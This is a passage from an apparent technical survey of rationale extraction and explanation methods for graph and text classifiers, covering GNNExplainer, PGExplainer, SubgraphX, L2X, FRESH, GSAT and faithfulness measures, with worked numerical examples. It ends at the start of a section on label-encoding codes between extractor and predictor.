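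The formula gives a high score to a confident prediction of any class, even one that contradicts the full-input prediction. If we apply it literally to one molecule, A has an entropy of 0.500 and scores 0.325 − 0.500 = −0.175, although true mutual information can never be negative. B has an entropy of 0.056 and scores 0.269. A rationale that gave "mutagenic" a probability of 0.01 would also score 0.269, even though it reverses the prediction.

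Ying and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by replacing the conditional entropy with a cross-entropy against a chosen label. PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), starts from the same mutual information but replaces it with a cross-entropy against the full distribution. GNNExplainer's loss is lower for B, while PGExplainer's is lower for A. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* describes the two explainers as sharing one objective, which is true only of their starting point.

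GNNExplainer's loss needs two more terms, because the cross-entropy alone sets no price on size and allows every edge to stay partly included. Ying and colleagues describe these penalties in words. Written out for a mask with weights *w*, the loss is roughly

$$L = -\log P\big(\hat y \mid A\odot w\big) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_e w_e \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_e\big[-w_e\log w_e-(1-w_e)\log(1-w_e)\big].$$

Here ŷ is the predicted class, *A* is the table showing which atoms share a bond, and *A*⊙*w* is the same table with each bond multiplied by its weight. The first penalty grows with the total weight. The second is the entropy of each mask weight, which is separate from the entropy of the prediction. It is 0 for a weight of 0 or 1 and has a maximum of 0.69 at 0.5, so this penalty pushes the weights towards a hard mask. GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features, with separate penalties.

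### One training run

For the 20-bond molecule, a run of GNNExplainer goes as follows.

1. Run the trained model on the whole molecule and record the predicted class, "mutagenic". From here on, the model's own parameters stay frozen.
2. Give each bond an adjustable number, and pass it through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. If every number starts at 0, every weight starts at 0.5.
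3. Run the frozen model on the molecule with its bonds at these weights, and read off the probability of "mutagenic".
4. Add the two penalties to the cross-entropy to get the loss.
5. Calculate how the loss would change with each of the 20 numbers, and move each number slightly in the direction that lowers it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, which Ying and colleagues do 100 to 300 times.
7. Remove the bonds with low weights. For graph classification, keep only the largest connected piece of what remains.

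Ying and colleagues choose the threshold in the last step so that the explanation has at least a set size, 10 on their real-world datasets. Neither the threshold nor the choice of the largest piece appears in the loss. If the molecule has NO2 groups at both ends, training may give both high weights, but the final step can still discard one. Checking whether the hard rationale reproduces the prediction therefore requires running the model on it.

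The gap between the soft and hard masks may be large. Ying and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, a standard optimiser that normally changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each update. After three hundred updates, a weight that started at 0.5 would then be between 0.43 and 0.57. If those settings are exact, the threshold separates bonds whose weights are nearly equal, and the model never received an input like the final rationale during training.

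The original problem is to find a distribution over hard subgraphs whose average loss is low, but GNNExplainer measures the loss at the average subgraph, which is the soft mask. Ying and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality. They say it gives an upper bound if the loss is convex, though they acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption. For a convex loss, the inequality gives a lower bound on the average loss, so even then a good soft mask would not guarantee good hard subgraphs. Their experiments support the method better, because they found that it often arrives at good explanations.

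### When the target is the true label

GNNExplainer's loss can also use the true label instead of the predicted one. Ying and colleagues say that the predicted label is used to explain why the model predicts a certain class, and the true label to find out how to make it predict a desired class.

The choice matters only when the model is wrong. Suppose the molecule is in fact harmless. Measured against the true label, candidate A has a loss of 1.6 and B a loss of 4.6, because both make the model predict "mutagenic". Training would move away from both and towards whatever makes the model predict "not mutagenic", which might be a carboxyl group whose influence was too weak to decide the original prediction. A developer who wanted to know why the model made its mistake would see evidence against the prediction instead of the evidence that led to it.

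*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proves a limit on how far explanations of a model and of the true labels can diverge. With two classes, a rationale that captures everything about the model's output can still leave some information about the true label unexplained, up to the entropy of the model's error rate. The proof assumes that a rationale found in one graph is also the rationale of any other graph that contains it. Luo and colleagues' GNN is wrong on about 13 per cent of test molecules in the mutagenicity dataset. At that error rate the limit is 0.39 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a two-class label, so even a perfect explanation of the model could be a poor guide to what makes a molecule mutagenic.

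### What one more bond costs

The size penalty determines how far the predicted probability can fall when a bond is dropped from the rationale. GNNExplainer's size coefficient is 0.005, so if each bond counts once, dropping one reduces the penalty by 0.005. Under the hard loss, if a rationale gives a probability of 0.80, dropping a bond lowers the total loss as long as the probability stays above 0.796. With a coefficient of 0.05, that threshold would be 0.761.

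The coefficient on the size penalty can decide which rationale training selects. Suppose a candidate C has 12 bonds and reproduces the prediction exactly, while A has four bonds and a divergence of 0.037. Under the soft loss with a coefficient of 0.005, the total loss is 0.382 for A and 0.385 for C, so training should prefer A. With a coefficient of 0.004, the totals are 0.378 for A and 0.373 for C, so training should prefer C, which is three times as large, even though the model being explained is the same. A published explanation therefore depends partly on this coefficient, which readers rarely see.

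Luo and colleagues describe an optional budget for PGExplainer, which penalises edges only when their total weight exceeds a set amount. GraphMask, another explainer for GNNs, limits the change in the output instead. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (not the 2020 survey of nearly the same name), describes it as keeping as few edges as possible while the output stays within a set divergence of the original. With a tolerance of 0.05, A would qualify and B would not, whatever their sizes. This seems the easiest setting to defend, since a user can more readily say how much change in a prediction is acceptable than how much probability a bond is worth.

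### A network that produces the masks

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for each molecule. PGExplainer instead trains one small network on many molecules, and that network then produces a mask for a new molecule in a single pass. For each bond, the network takes the frozen GNN's embeddings of the two atoms and returns a score ω. When the task is to classify a node, the network also takes the embedding of the node being classified, because an edge that matters for one node may be irrelevant to another.

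During training, PGExplainer turns each score into a random weight:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega + \log\varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon)}{\tau}\right),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is called the temperature. At a temperature near zero, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, and a bond with a score of 2 comes out near 1 in 88 per cent of draws. Training then sees something close to hard subgraphs, and the formula still has a slope that an optimiser can follow. Higher temperatures blur the weights. Luo and colleagues start at 5 and finish at 2 because they found that relatively high temperatures worked well. With ε at its midpoint, a bond with a score of 2 has a weight of 0.60 at the start and 0.73 at the end, so the masks are still fairly soft.

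For each sampled mask, the frozen GNN makes a prediction. Training updates only the mask network, to reduce the cross-entropy between this prediction and the GNN's prediction on the full molecule. Because the mask network uses the same parameters for every molecule, it can't fit quirks in the GNN's behaviour on each one separately. There is still a risk that it will encode the predicted class in its choice of bonds, because the atom embeddings already contain information about their surroundings.

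Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer is up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer on new inputs, not counting the time to train the mask network. It also ranked the edges of known patterns better, by up to 24.7 per cent on graph classification. On all but one of their synthetic datasets, it did about as well without any size or entropy penalty. The penalties may still be needed for a compact rationale, because the measure they used depends only on the order of the edges. A mask that gives every edge a weight above 0.9 can still rank them perfectly.

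### Searching without a mask

SubgraphX tests actual subgraphs instead of using soft masks. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and mainly explores the promising branches. The root is the whole molecule, and each move removes one atom and its bonds. If the molecule splits, the search keeps the largest piece. It descends the tree 20 times, choosing moves by combining past results with a bonus for rarely tried branches, and returns the best subgraph below a set size.

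SubgraphX scores a subgraph with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It draws random sets of nearby atoms and measures how much the predicted probability rises when the subgraph is added to each set. It sets the features of all absent atoms to zero. If the set is empty, the rise measures the effect of the subgraph alone, much as a sufficiency test does, and if the set contains every other atom, the rise is Fid+.

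Averaging over sets gives credit to duplicated evidence, which Fid+ misses. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.9 when either or both of a molecule's two NO2 groups are present, and 0.1 when neither is. With the two groups as the only players, each has a Shapley value of 0.4, because it is added first in half of the orderings and then raises the probability by 0.8. But the Shapley value doesn't measure how closely a subgraph matches the full-input prediction. A subgraph that raises the probability to 0.99 gets more credit than one that raises it to 0.9, so in the two-candidate example SubgraphX is biased towards overshooting in the same way as a hard target.

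SubgraphX's search is slow. On 50 molecules of about 25 atoms each, Yuan and colleagues measured 78 seconds per molecule, compared with 16 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.02 seconds for PGExplainer, which first needed 362 seconds of training.

### The original model or a new one

In all of these methods, the original model reads the rationale. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, do something that looks similar and answers a different question. Their method, L2X, trains two new networks together. A selector scores the words of a review and samples a fixed number of them, and a second network tries to predict the original model's output from those words, with zeros in place of the rest. Training maximises

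$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c} P_m(c\mid x)\,\log g(c\mid x_S)\Big],$$

where *P_m* is the original model's prediction from the full text *x*, *x_S* is the text with only the selected words left, and *g* is the second network. This is cross-entropy matching with a soft target and the sign reversed. The original model supplies the target and never reads the selection during training.

The best output *g* can learn for a given selection is an average of the original model's predictions over all the reviews that lead to it. Suppose the original model gives "negative" an average probability of 0.9 across the reviews from which the selector picks "tedious mess". Then *g* will learn to output 0.9 for those two words. If the original model outputs only 0.6 when given the words alone, the divergence is 0 for *g*, which makes the words fully sufficient, and 0.226 for the original model, which makes them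 clearly insufficient.

A worse problem arises when words tend to occur together. For example, a classifier might rely on "tedious" and ignore "runtime", while reviewers rarely mention the runtime unless they also found the film tedious. The second network could then predict the classifier's output quite well from "runtime", and the loss would barely penalize the selector for choosing it. A low L2X loss therefore shows that the selected words carry information about the model's prediction, but not that the model used them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which treats L2X as training a surrogate for the original model, adds that the method's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the original model outputs the true class probabilities given the full input and the surrogate outputs the true probabilities given the selection.

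One reason to accept these costs is that the original model learned from whole reviews and may respond strangely to two words surrounded by blanks, whereas the second network trains on exactly that kind of input. But a claim about faithfulness must eventually be tested on the original model. Chen and colleagues do this after training by measuring post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the original model predicts the same class when the unselected words are replaced with zeros. For a classifier of film reviews averaging 231 words, ten selected words preserved the class in over 90 per cent of cases. For a model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, four of the 49 patches in an image were enough in 95.8 per cent of cases. These figures show that the selections work for the original models too, but like the accuracy form of Fid−, they measure only whether the class stays the same.

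### Mask optimisation for text

The approach behind GNNExplainer also works on words. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, present a method called MaRC that fits one mask per text to a frozen classifier. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so MaRC can blend a word with a neutral filler:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,b,$$

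where λ is the word's mask weight and *b* is the padding token that models learn to ignore because it only fills up short texts. The complement swaps the two weights. MaRC then minimises

$$-\log P(c\mid\tilde x) + \log P(c\mid\tilde x^{\,\mathrm{comp}}) + \alpha\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)^{2} + \Omega_\sigma,$$

with *c* as the class to explain and *n* as the number of words. The first term rewards sufficiency with a hard target. The second rewards a complement that no longer supports the class, which GNNExplainer's loss leaves out. The third is the size penalty, and because it squares the average weight, each extra word costs more as the rationale grows.

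The two prediction terms are on very different scales. Raising the rationale's probability from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.21, while lowering the complement's probability from 0.30 to 0.01 lowers it by 3.4. Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially by leaving a complement that the model firmly assigns to another class, although necessity only requires removing the support for the original class. For the film review, this would reward leaving all the praise outside the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß mention an alternative that scores one class without suppressing the others, which would let words that indicate several classes stay in the rationale.

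The last term, Ω_σ, encourages connected phrases. Each word has a strength and a spread, and a word with a wide spread pulls its neighbours' weights towards its own. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that "good" means something different after "not", and that a reader needs the surrounding words to know that "not" is absent. This preference is sensible for readable rationales, but it is based on how people read, so it can add words that had no effect on the classifier. Only the other terms of the loss can remove them. Brinner and Zarrieß report state-of-the-art results on a paragraph-level extraction task without training a specialised model for it.

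### When the loss is also the test

A rationale trained by cross-entropy matching will usually have a good Fid−, because the training loss and Fid− both compare the prediction from the rationale with the prediction from the full input. A good score is therefore mostly evidence that the optimisation worked.

A search over many fragments can find one with a good Fid− by chance. The 20-bond molecule has 4,845 possible sets of four bonds. If a model responded to these fragments at random, with every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, about 97 of the sets would still give a probability within 0.01 of the original 0.90. An explainer that searched well would find one of them and report an almost perfect Fid−, even though that set would explain the prediction no better than any other. Real models are less erratic, and requiring the bonds to be connected leaves fewer sets to choose from,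 but picking the best of thousands of candidates always inflates the score. GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and MaRC all run a new search on each input and are then scored on that same input.

Testing a trained selector on new inputs, as PGExplainer and L2X allow, removes some of this advantage, but it can't correct a fault in the measure. If the model's predictions on small fragments are generally odd, a selector can learn to exploit that on new molecules too.

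Chan and colleagues increase the overlap between training and evaluation in UNIREX. They train the classifier and the extractor together, with losses based on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and then use the same two measures to evaluate faithfulness. Their best version beat the baselines by an average of 32.9 per cent on a combined measure of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance, and its faithfulness carried over to unseen datasets and tasks. But the training also changes the classifier, which learns to keep its prediction when it reads only the top-ranked words and to lose confidence without them. The rationales may well be faithful to this new classifier, but they can't explain an ordinary one that is already deployed.

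Comparisons between explainers have the same bias. On the 50 molecules that Yuan and colleagues used to time the explainers, SubgraphX had an Fid+ of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. But SubgraphX searches for subgraphs whose presence raises the prediction in many contexts, including the one that Fid+ measures, while the other two train only for sufficiency. This difference in objectives probably explains some of the gap.

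A poor match to the full-input prediction is more informative than a good one. If the divergence is still large after an explainer has directly optimised the match, either the search failed or no rationale of that size is sufficient. A good match needs support from a measure that was not optimised in training. For GNNExplainer this could be Fid+, and for L2X it is the original model's response to the selected words.

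## Is a model faithful to its rationale if it predicts only from that rationale?

A post-hoc rationale needs testing because the model it explains has read the whole input. A self-explaining model seems to avoid this problem, because its predictor receives only the rationale. Jain, Pinter and colleagues call such a rationale faithful by construction, no matter how complicated the predictor is (*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, 2020).

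The guarantee is real but narrow, because it would also hold for an extractor that picked words at random. Jain and colleagues showed people random unbroken passages from film reviews, each 30 per cent of the review's length, and people classified 84 per cent of the reviews correctly. With passages chosen by Jain and colleagues' own system, they classified 92 per cent correctly. A predictor trained on random passages might therefore be fairly accurate, and every passage would count as faithful. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why the extractor selected a rationale or how the predictor used it.

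### Training a hard selection

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early text version. Their extractor gives each word a probability of selection and then draws a 0 or a 1 for it. The predictor reads the selected words and outputs a rating. If *z_t* is the draw for word *t*, *x* the text, *g* the predictor and *y* the true rating, the cost is

$$\mathrm{cost}(z) = \|g(z,x)-y\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

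The terms penalise prediction errors, long rationales and broken-up rationales. The third term counts switches between selected and unselected words. In the film review, "tedious mess" has the same length penalty as the separate words "plot" and "mess". If the full stop counts as a token, the phrase has two switches and the separate words have four.

Lei and colleagues describe a rationale as words that lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text, but their loss compares the prediction from the rationale with the true rating, not with a prediction from the full text. A rationale is therefore "sufficient" if it is enough to get the right answer. This differs from the cross-entropy matching that post-hoc explainers use.

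A tiny change in the extractor usually leaves a hard selection as it was, which gives the optimiser no slope to follow. The average cost over all possible selections does have a slope, but a beer review of average length (145 words) has about 4 × 10⁴³ selections. Lei and colleagues use an identity to estimate the slope from a few samples:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z\mid x)}{\partial\theta}\Big],$$

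where θ stands for the extractor's parameters. Suppose the extractor keeps "tedious" with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.1 with the word and 0.5 without it. Take the slope with respect to the score that the sigmoid function turns into this probability. A sample that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.05, and a sample that drops it gives −0.25. The average is −0.10, which is correct and tells training to raise the score. But half of the samples point the wrong way, and a real review has a draw like this for every word.

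The method still worked well on 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Annotators had marked which sentences were about each aspect in 994 reviews. Of the words the method selected for appearance, 96.3 per cent were in sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6 per cent for an attention model. This comparison measures plausibility, and the only argument for faithfulness was the method's design.

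### When both networks settle on a poor selection

Joint training can leave the extractor and predictor stuck on poor rationales. Suppose the extractor starts by selecting the opening words of each review, which are only weakly related to the verdict. The predictor learns to use them and gives the true label a probability of 0.6, for a cross-entropy of 0.51. If the extractor then selects "tedious mess", the predictor hasn't been trained on such phrases and outputs 0.5, so the loss rises to 0.69. A predictor trained on such phrases might reach 0.9 and a loss of 0.11, but the current predictor can't learn to use phrases it never receives. Neither network can improve the result by changing alone. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) named this problem interlocking.

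Jain and colleagues trained Lei's model from five random starting points on SST, a set of film-review sentences. Its macro F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. They attribute this spread to noisy gradient estimates from sampling, though interlocking would produce similar results. They also tested a model by Bastings and colleagues that passes the gradient through the selection without this sampling method, and its scores on news articles ranged from 0.18 to 0.78. Noisy gradients are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both models also tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues had to impose a fixed length before comparing them.

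Some remedies keep the joint training. The 2021 paper on interlocking adds another predictor that reads the text through soft attention weights, so the extractor also gets a training signal from words it did not select. *FR* (folded rationalization, 2022) uses one encoder for both the extractor and the predictor.

Jain and colleagues train the parts separately, in a method called FRESH:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and score each token by its attention weight or gradient.
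2. Keep the top-scoring tokens, or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone, and use it for all predictions.

The scores from the first step need not be faithful, because the rationale explains only the classifier from the last step. So attention weights can be useful here even if they poorly explain the model that produced them. On film reviews, FRESH scored 0.94 with 30 per cent of the text, against 0.95 for a full-text classifier and 0.87 for Lei's model. On the SST sentences, it scored 0.81, against 0.90 for the full-text classifier, but all five of its runs scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

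The trade-off for this stability is that someone has to set the length of the extracts in advance, and the extractor can't learn from the new classifier's errors. FRESH also can't explain a model that is already in use, since it replaces that model with another one.

### An information penalty on graphs

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, keep joint training and control the predictor's input with noise. Their method, GSAT, gives each edge *e* a probability *p_e* of being kept. In every training pass it draws a random graph from these probabilities, and the predictor reads the result. The extractor and predictor share one GNN except for their last layers. The loss is

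$$-\log P(y\mid G_S) + \beta\sum_e\Big[p_e\log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\Big],$$

where *G_S* is the randomly drawn graph, *y* is the true label, β sets the strength of the penalty and *r* is 0.7 by default. The bracket is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that keeps the edge with probability *p_e* and one that keeps it with probability 0.7.

Before multiplying by β, the penalty is zero for an edge with a probability of 0.7, 0.36 for one that is always kept, and 1.20 for one that is always dropped. The predictor can't rely on a bond that is missing from 30 per cent of the passes. The loss therefore favours accepting the 0.36 penalty for the bonds the predictor needs and leaving the others at about 0.7. Miao and colleagues take the edges with probabilities near 1 as the rationale.

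GSAT's penalty limits information instead of size, so the rationale can be large in one molecule and small in another. But the penalty also lets an irrelevant bond reach the predictor in about 70 per cent of training passes, so the predictor doesn't read only the rationale. It may learn to ignore the other bonds, but users have to test whether it does.

Miao and colleagues prove that the correct subgraph optimizes the information objective behind GSAT, assuming that the label is an invertible function of that subgraph, apart from independent noise. The label must then also determine the subgraph, so all mutagenic molecules would have to share one pattern. But the mutagenicity benchmark counts both NO2 and NH2 as correct.

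In their tests, GSAT ranked the bonds of these groups far above the others. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct bond outranks a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 99.6 per cent, compared with 62.0 for GNNExplainer and 60.9 for PGExplainer. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, the GNN lost almost no accuracy with GSAT, scoring 76.5 compared with 76.7 without it. This result is an exception to the loss of performance that Chan and colleagues report for self-explaining models.

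Miao and colleagues argue that post-hoc explainers do worse because the fixed model never learned to predict from subgraphs. Their evidence is that PGExplainer and GraphMask ranked the correct bonds well after 5 to 10 rounds of training and then got worse, while their losses kept falling. Miao and colleagues call this overfitting, and they may be right, but the AUC measures agreement with known chemistry, so it can't rule out that the fixed model used the other bonds the explainers ranked highly.

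### How the complement leaks into the prediction

Even when a graph model is supposed to predict from the rationale alone, information about the complement can reach the predictor. Azzolin and colleagues list four requirements for preventing this, illustrated below with a molecule whose rationale is NO2.

- The predictor has to start from raw features, because the numbers that the extractor computed for the nitrogen atom already reflect the neighbouring ring.
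- Excluded bonds need a weight of exactly zero, because a soft weight still lets a weakened message through.
- The readout must pool only the rationale's atoms. Otherwise the other atoms still contribute their own features to the final list of numbers, even when all of their bonds are gone.
- Messages must travel only between neighbouring atoms. Some GNNs add a virtual node connected to every atom, and information from the ring can reach the NO2 group through it.

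None of the examined models met all four requirements in every version. GSAT, for example, has soft weights and pools all atoms, and some versions use a virtual node.

Azzolin and colleagues added the missing requirements and measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Their score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. They measure sufficiency by deleting random edges from the complement or replacing it with the complement of another graph, and necessity by deleting edges from the rationale. The table gives some of the results, averaged over five runs. RAGE, CIGA and LECI are other self-explaining GNNs.

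| Model and dataset | Change | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGE, BaMS | exact zeros | 96 → 97 | 33 → 46 |
| RAGE, BBBP | exact zeros | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| GSAT, Motif2 | exact zeros | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| GSAT, Motif-Size | rationale readout | 90 → 90 | 60 → 65 |
| CIGA, Motif2 | raw features | 46 → 53 | 38 → 49 |
| LECI, CMNIST | zeros, readout, local messages | 26 → 75 | 48 → 61 |
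| LECI, LBAPcore | zeros, readout, local messages | 71 → 59 | 43 → 21 |

BaMS and the two Motif datasets contain artificial graphs with planted patterns. BBBP contains compounds labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain, CMNIST contains coloured handwritten digits turned into graphs, and LBAPcore contains molecules from chemical assays. The CIGA and LECI results come from test graphs that differ systematically from the training graphs.

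Exact zeros helped RAGE on every dataset but badly hurt GSAT on Motif2. GSAT's accuracy on the training graphs also fell to about 50 per cent, so the training itself had failed. To train with exact zeros, Azzolin and colleagues used the hard mask to make each prediction and the soft mask to compute the gradient, and this mismatch can push training in the wrong direction. The Motif2 result is stronger evidence that hard selections are difficult to train than that exact zeros are undesirable.

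LECI's drop on LBAPcore has a different cause. An ordinary GNN that uses the whole molecule scores 69.7 per cent on this dataset, almost the same as LECI's original 71. LECI gives nearly every bond the same weight, which suggests that it did not isolate a small part of the molecule to predict from. Stricter rules then remove information that its predictions depend on.

The rationale readout improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. This probably understates its value, because the version tested only scales each atom by the average weight of its bonds, so an atom outside the rationale can still contribute a little.

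### The extractor still reads the whole input

Even if the predictor receives only the rationale, the extractor reads the whole input to choose it, so the text or atoms left out can still affect the prediction. Suppose the extractor selects a molecule's NO2 group, and a chemist then changes a carboxyl group at the far end. If the extractor now selects part of the ring, the prediction may change, although the predictor never received the carboxyl group. In that case the predictor is faithful to its input, but the rationale fails the sufficiency test for the model as a whole. The extractor's choice of atoms could even encode the label for the predictor.

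According to Azzolin and colleagues, this gap would close if the extractor always returned the same subgraph however the complement changed, and the predictor had no leaks. The rationale would then be strictly sufficient. They call this a conceptual blueprint because nobody has a practical way to guarantee such an extractor.

The same reasoning explains how a self-explaining model can have a poor Fid−. Testing the four-bond rationale means running the whole model, including the extractor, on those four bonds. If the extractor returns all four, a predictor without leaks gives the same answer and Fid− is 0. If the extractor drops one, the predictor receives a new input and may give a different answer.

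Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, compared the models' own rationales with random subgraphs of the same size, using an unfaithfulness score where lower is better. On BBBP, a model called GISST scored 0.22 with its own rationales and 0.15 with random subgraphs. GISST's result varied a lot between runs, so random subgraphs may not really be better, but its rationales showed no advantage on this measure. On a set of 188 molecules, ProtGNN's rationales and the random subgraphs both scored 0.00. Other combinations of model and dataset did better than random. For example, one version of PIGNN scored 0.07 on BBBP, against 0.16 for random subgraphs.

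These results are weaker evidence against faithfulness by construction than they might seem, because two of the models, ProtGNN and PIGNN, never restricted their predictors to the rationale. They predict by comparing the input with prototypes, which are patterns learned from training examples, and then translate the match back into a subgraph. Christiansen and colleagues suspect that this translation is inexact. GISST is closer to the extractor–predictor design, but it uses soft weights. The experiment does show that the term "self-explaining" covers models with quite different guarantees.

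### Running an extractor on its own output

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a self-explaining GNN receives its own rationale as input. The extractor scores the graph's edges, and those scores are used to weaken or remove some of them. The extractor then scores the edges of the reduced graph. The two sets of scores often differ, even though the network's parameters are the same.

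The direct cause is message passing. Weakening some bonds changes the numbers at nearby atoms, and the extractor computes its scores from those numbers. Most of the score changes occur on edges outside the known correct pattern, while edges inside it keep similar scores. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a direct signal for some edges, such as a feature of the two atoms, and scores the rest mainly by their context.

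They tested this idea by varying the size penalty on an artificial dataset. If context determines an edge's score, the score should change most where the neighbouring scores change most. With a weak penalty, the correlation between these changes was stronger for unimportant edges than for important ones. With a very strong penalty, important edges also became sensitive to their context, and accuracy fell from about 95–97 per cent to 81 per cent. The results fit the hypothesis but don't directly identify the proposed signals.

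Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the scores. If an edge scores *m*₁ on the first run and *m*₂ on the second, its new score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\,|m_1-m_2|)\,m_1\big),$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 2, an edge that scores 0.90 and then 0.80 ends at 0.72, while one that scores 0.95 and then 0.50 ends at about 0.10. The unstable edge started with the higher score and is now far below the other.

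The correction improved agreement with the known patterns in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four kinds of GNN, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It added only 4 to 6 per cent to the computing time. Its effect on faithfulness was mixed. Fid− improved from 2.07 to 1.12 per cent for one model on the benzene dataset, but worsened from 0.37 to 1.22 per cent for another on the mutagenicity dataset. Tai and colleagues think this is partly because the corrected graphs are unlike those the model was trained on.

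Consistency alone is also too weak a test of faithfulness, because an extractor that always selected the same irrelevant atom would be perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is more informative, because it shows that the complement influenced the selection and could have influenced the prediction too.

### The right subgraph can still fail in a new domain

Some self-explaining GNNs are designed to predict reliably across domains, which are groups of inputs that differ systematically. For example, a chemist might train a model on molecules from one laboratory and use it on molecules from another, where NO2 groups are attached to different structures. The model is supposed to find the part of a molecule that determines the label in both sets and ignore the rest.

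Azzolin and colleagues prove that finding this part is not enough. If the extractor selects exactly the right subgraph but that subgraph is not strictly sufficient, some change to the complement alters the prediction. The domains also differ in the complement, so the prediction can change when the model moves to a new domain. This argument assumes that a new domain could contain the harmful change. A model that fails only on chemically impossible molecules might still generalise well.

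They also bound the difference between the average probability that the model gives the true label in the training domain and in the new one:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[p(y\mid G)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[p(y\mid G)]\Big| \le \mathbb{E}\big[k_1\lambda_{\text{structure}} + k_2\lambda_{\text{features}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}\big].$$

Each λ is the sum of its values in the two domains. The first two λs measure how far the selected subgraph is from the right one, in its edges and in its node features. The third measures how much the prediction changes when the complement changes. *k*₁ and *k*₂ limit how quickly the model's output can change with its input. If the selection is perfect, only the third λ remains. If the prediction then changes by an average of 0.05 in the training domain and 0.15 in the new one, the gap could be as large as 0.20.

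Researchers usually check whether the model selected the right edges, but the bound suggests they should also check the node features and sufficiency. Features can be wrong even when the edges are right, for example when the extractor passes on values it computed instead of the raw features.

Azzolin and colleagues compared nine combinations of model and dataset. The gaps in probability and accuracy between domains tended to be smaller when the selected subgraphs were both closer to the right one and more faithful, with correlations of −0.83 for probability and −0.74 for accuracy. CIGA tended to select better subgraphs than GSAT, but those subgraphs were less sufficient, and CIGA's predictions still changed a lot between domains. Because there are only nine points and the measure combines faithfulness with finding the right subgraph, the correlations can't show how much faithfulness contributes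 by itself.

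## Can a rationale encode the label without explaining it?

An extractor reads the whole input, so it can infer the label and then select words that encode it for the predictor. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which the extractor selects the first word of a text if the label is 0 and the last word if the label is 1. The predictor then gets every label right just by checking which end of the text the word came from.

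For the review that ends in "tedious mess", this code might select "The", and the predictor would answer "negative" with full confidence. This one-word rationale would be sufficient for this predictor and as compact as possible, but "The" has nothing to do with why the review is negative. Yu and colleagues call this failure degeneration. It is a form of label encoding, because the extractor's choice of word conveys the label to the predictor, regardless of what the word means. Label encoding differs from leakage through features or mask weights, and can occur even when the predictor has no such leaks.

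### The extractor has to know the answer first

The code works only if the extractor has already classified the review, so the predictor only decodes the result. An extractor that couldn't tell good reviews from bad ones would pick the wrong end half the time, and the predictor would do no better than chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that any jointly trained extractor and predictor may develop such a code if the extractor has enough capacity to guess the label accurately.

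The usual training loss does not discourage rationales that encode the label without explaining it. Under Lei and colleagues' loss, for example, selecting "The" as a code incurs half the length penalty of selecting "tedious mess" and gives the predictor at least as much information about the label, so the loss slightly favors the code.

Yu and colleagues also propose an extractor that increases the risk of a rationale encoding the label without explaining it. They were concerned that an extractor might fail to infer the label and select misleading words, so their "introspective" extractor starts with a label that an ordinary classifier predicts from the full text. They acknowledge that once this classifier is accurate, the extractor only needs to pass on the predicted label.

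A negative beer review illustrates the result. It describes a cloudy, "pretty gross" drink with no head and no lacing. The introspective extractor, trained only to cooperate with its predictor, selected a full stop, "looks", "no" and "no". This selection leaves out every word that describes what was wrong with the beer. However, this is one example, and "no" carries a little sentiment, so it is weaker evidence than a selection of punctuation alone would be.

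### Why a code can be the best solution

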